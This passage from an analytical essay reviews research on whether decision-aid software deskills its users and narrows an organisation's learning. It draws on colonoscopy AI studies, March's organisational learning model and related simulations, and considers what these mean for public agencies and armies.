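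Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. A trial at the centres switched the software on or off according to the date, so the researchers could compare examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with examinations on the "off" days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the software. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

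| Examinations without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| At least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The detection rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). According to The Hospitalist, it fell in all four centres, though by very different amounts. There was no clear change in the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, but there were only about 50 in the first period and 41 in the second, so the study could easily have missed a moderate change. Alternatively, the doctors may mainly have overlooked less serious growths.

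The later group of patients was slightly younger than the earlier one, which should lower the detection rate, and had more men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex did not shrink the effect. The odds ratio was 0.73 in the raw figures and 0.69 after adjustment, where 1 would mean no change. But the adjustment could not account for anything the researchers did not record, and for more than a third of the patients they did not know the reason for the examination.

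A more serious weakness is that the study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the software, so a seasonal change or some other event that winter could explain the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, raises these alternative explanations and reports that its search found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

In a letter responding to the finding, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may have moved their attention from spotting growths to other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. This would be harmless as long as hospitals maintained the skills doctors need when the software fails. In a reply printed with the letter, the Polish researchers described their work as hypothesis-generating.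 They added that if doctors in the randomised trials had become worse on their days without AI, those trials exaggerated its benefit. In the extreme case of a six-point fall in every trial, about three quarters of the 8.1-point advantage would only make up for lost skill.

### A Norwegian trial that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is the best test since then. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

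| Share of examinations finding a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software. Neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start once the software was removed. The researchers had expected the improvement to last.

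The Norwegian findings weaken the case for deskilling but do not refute the Polish result, because the studies tested different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of vigilance among the Norwegians might have disappeared once they could no longer rely on the software. The Norwegian measure also excluded small polyps, which may be what the Polish doctors missed. The software had not helped the experienced Norwegians, so they may never have relied on it.

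The Norwegian and Polish results are also closer than the headlines suggest. The Norwegian odds ratio for experienced doctors was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12, and the Polish interval ran from 0.53 to 0.89. A true odds ratio of about 0.8 would fit both, and would mean that a doctor who used to find something in 28% of examinations found something in about 24%.

The result is harder to interpret for less experienced doctors. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and trainees tend to improve with time anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues see the same problem in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady after the software came into use.

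Looking for polyps relies on attention, which may recover in weeks. The accountants had lost knowledge of rules and procedures and needed about two years to rebuild it. Staff who reopen a benefit claim or an intelligence estimate mostly need that kind of knowledge.

### How agreement stops an organisation from learning

An organisation could keep its skilled people and still lose the ability to correct itself if they all come to believe the same things. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), the organisational theorist James March used a computer model to describe how this can happen.

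The model's world consists of 30 facts, each of which is either true or false. Fifty people start with random beliefs about them, and on some facts have no belief. The organisation also has a "code", meaning its shared rules and procedures, which starts empty. Nobody observes the facts directly. People learn from the code, and the code changes to match the people who know more than it does:

- If a person disagrees with the code about a fact, she adopts its belief in each round with a fixed probability, *p*₁.
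- The code takes account only of people who are right about more facts than it is. If most of them disagree with it on a point, it keeps its old belief with probability (1 − *p*₂)^*k*. Here *p*₂ is the code's rate of learning, and *k* is the number of these people who disagree minus the number who agree.

When *p*₂ is 0.5 and dissenters outnumber supporters by three, the code's belief stays the same only one time in eight. Dissenters can therefore correct the code quickly, if any remain. If the code does not change, only 10% of dissenting beliefs remain after one round when *p*₁ is 0.9, but about 35% remain after ten rounds when *p*₁ is 0.1.

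March found that organisations whose members conformed slowly to the organisation's code usually ended up knowing more, especially when the code itself learned fast. People who conform quickly copy the code's mistakes before it can learn from what they know. Once everybody agrees, learning stops and any remaining errors are permanent. If the facts then change, the organisation's knowledge decays because nobody holds a different belief. A modest turnover of staff helps because newcomers, though they know less on average than the people they replace, have not yet conformed.

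A decision aid could plausibly act like March's code. It gives everyone the same answer when they decide, so it may raise *p*₁, much as Allegheny's newer screeners followed the scores more closely than their senior colleagues did. If developers then retrain the aid on decisions that staff made by following it, the aid learns from its own earlier answers.

### Adding machine learning to the model

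In *Coordinating Human and Machine Learning for Effective Organizational Learning* (2021), Timo Sturm and colleagues ran simulations in which both people and machine-learning systems add to an organisation's knowledge, and people can adjust the systems. The machines reduced the need for people to explore new ideas. Human adjustments mostly helped, but under some conditions they had little effect or did harm. In a changing environment, relying on the machines could improve learning if the organisation invested heavily in setting them up and coordinated them well with its staff. These results are consistent with software making an organisation better at revising its decisions, but not if an agency buys the software and leaves it alone.

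Natarajan Balasubramanian, Yang Ye and Mingtao Xu are more pessimistic in *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2022). They argue that replacing human decisions with a model's reduces both the variety of ways an organisation does things and its understanding of why they work, which would make its learning more short-sighted. AccComp fits the point about understanding, since its accountants kept producing correct reports after they had stopped understanding them. But the argument is about replacing human decisions, so it should apply less to staff who still work through each case.

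*Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026), a preprint from the company CataX AI, simulates teams choosing between ways of working. Teams that kept all their earlier evidence did better when conditions stayed the same, with a net value per task of 0.480 against 0.452, but they were slower to switch when the ranking of the options reversed. An aid trained on ten years of decisions could be similarly slow to adjust after the law changes or a new kind of enemy appears.

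In Wang's second simulation, an auditor might be unable to tell from the public record whether two reviewers agreed because they made the same mistake or because one had copied the other. Reviewers cannot copy each other if each commits to a judgement before seeing the other's.

### What people know that the machine does not

*Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (2021), by Andreas Fügener, Jörn Grahl, Alok Gupta and Wolfgang Ketter, reports the experiment closest to March's concern. Participants classified images with or without advice from an AI. With advice, individuals became more accurate, but their answers converged and their "unique human knowledge" (what people know and the AI does not) shrank.

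A decision aid can make each member of a group more accurate but the group as a whole less accurate. Suppose five analysts answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 70% chance of being right, and make their mistakes independently. A majority of them will be right about 84% of the time. If all five always follow an aid that is right 80% of the time, each analyst improves by ten points, but the majority is now right only 80% of the time. The analysts also never disagree, so nobody has a reason to recheck the 20% of answers that are wrong.

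Fügener and colleagues used their experimental data to simulate groups, and found that groups of people who had received AI advice were far less effective than groups of people who had not. Personalised advice worked better than giving everyone the same advice, for both individuals and groups.

Whether the accuracy gained from an aid outweighs the lost variety in people's judgments depends on how the organisation uses its staff. A group that pools independent answers gains a lot from variety. A welfare office usually assigns one officer to a claim, so variety helps there only if a second officer reviews the case later. Advice that makes every officer more accurate may therefore be worth the conformity for first decisions, but it makes reviews less able to find mistakes.

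### What would have to be true in agencies and armies

None of this research was done in an army or a public agency. The accounting case would carry over only if staff stopped doing the work themselves, as they did when Michigan automated its fraud findings, and if the institution left their unaided skill untested. Where staff still read the file, as in Allegheny, the loss should be smaller. Armies are better placed than AccComp to test unaided skill because they hold exercises, although the Patriot crews' experience suggests that weaknesses found in training may not be fixed. Some fear that junior intelligence analysts will never learn to reason from raw reports, which would put them in a similar position to the two accountants who arrived at the same time as the program.

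Recovery might be harder for an agency with a secret targeting or surveillance system than for AccComp. The firm could consult published tax law, outside courses and a vendor that still understood the calculations. The agency may be able to consult only the vendor, whose product is in doubt. It would at least need to keep old versions of the software and their input data, since AccComp's accountants relearned much of their job from files in a program the firm no longer used.

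March's result depends on an organisation being able to recognise the people who know more than its code, and many agencies cannot do this. Accountants eventually hear from the tax office when they are wrong, and endoscopists learn from a laboratory whether a growth was an adenoma. But an air force that does not find out who died in a strike cannot tell which of its analysts had the better judgement, so a variety of opinions would not correct its rules. It would need better feedback before protecting dissent could help.

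An army could also go wrong by relying on the model's conclusions about turnover. Newcomers in March's model bring fresh beliefs with little downside, but a soldier who rotates into a Patriot crew may not know how the system fails. Her ignorance helps only if it leads her to question something that experienced crews take for granted, and somebody with authority listens.

Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose measuring these risks before an organisation automates a role. Their protocol, from the AI laboratory of the bank Santander, scores risks such as the loss of unwritten knowledge and the lack of a manual fallback from 0 to 1, and normally blocks automation when a score reaches 0.70. But one of their examples, a loan-approval role with no manual fallback, scores 0.61 for resilience and passes that check. Other checks can still require a person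 to supervise the software, which is roughly the position AccComp's accountants held. The weights used in the scores come from the laboratory's internal consensus, and the examples are stylised, so the protocol is useful as a list of questions but not as a measurement.

A better, more direct test would be for an agency to introduce an aid in some offices before others and have all of them decide without it on randomly chosen days. Comparing the offices would separate the aid's effect from changes that affected everyone, which the Polish study could not do. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest something similar for hospitals, with separate records of performance with and without AI and scheduled practice with the software off. Nobody has shown that such practice preserves skill, and if the aid is good, decisions will be worse while it is off. On the trials' figures, switching it off for 1,000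 colonoscopies would mean finding adenomas in about 80 fewer patients. A benefits office can avoid most of that harm by practising on closed cases, and an army by practising in exercises.
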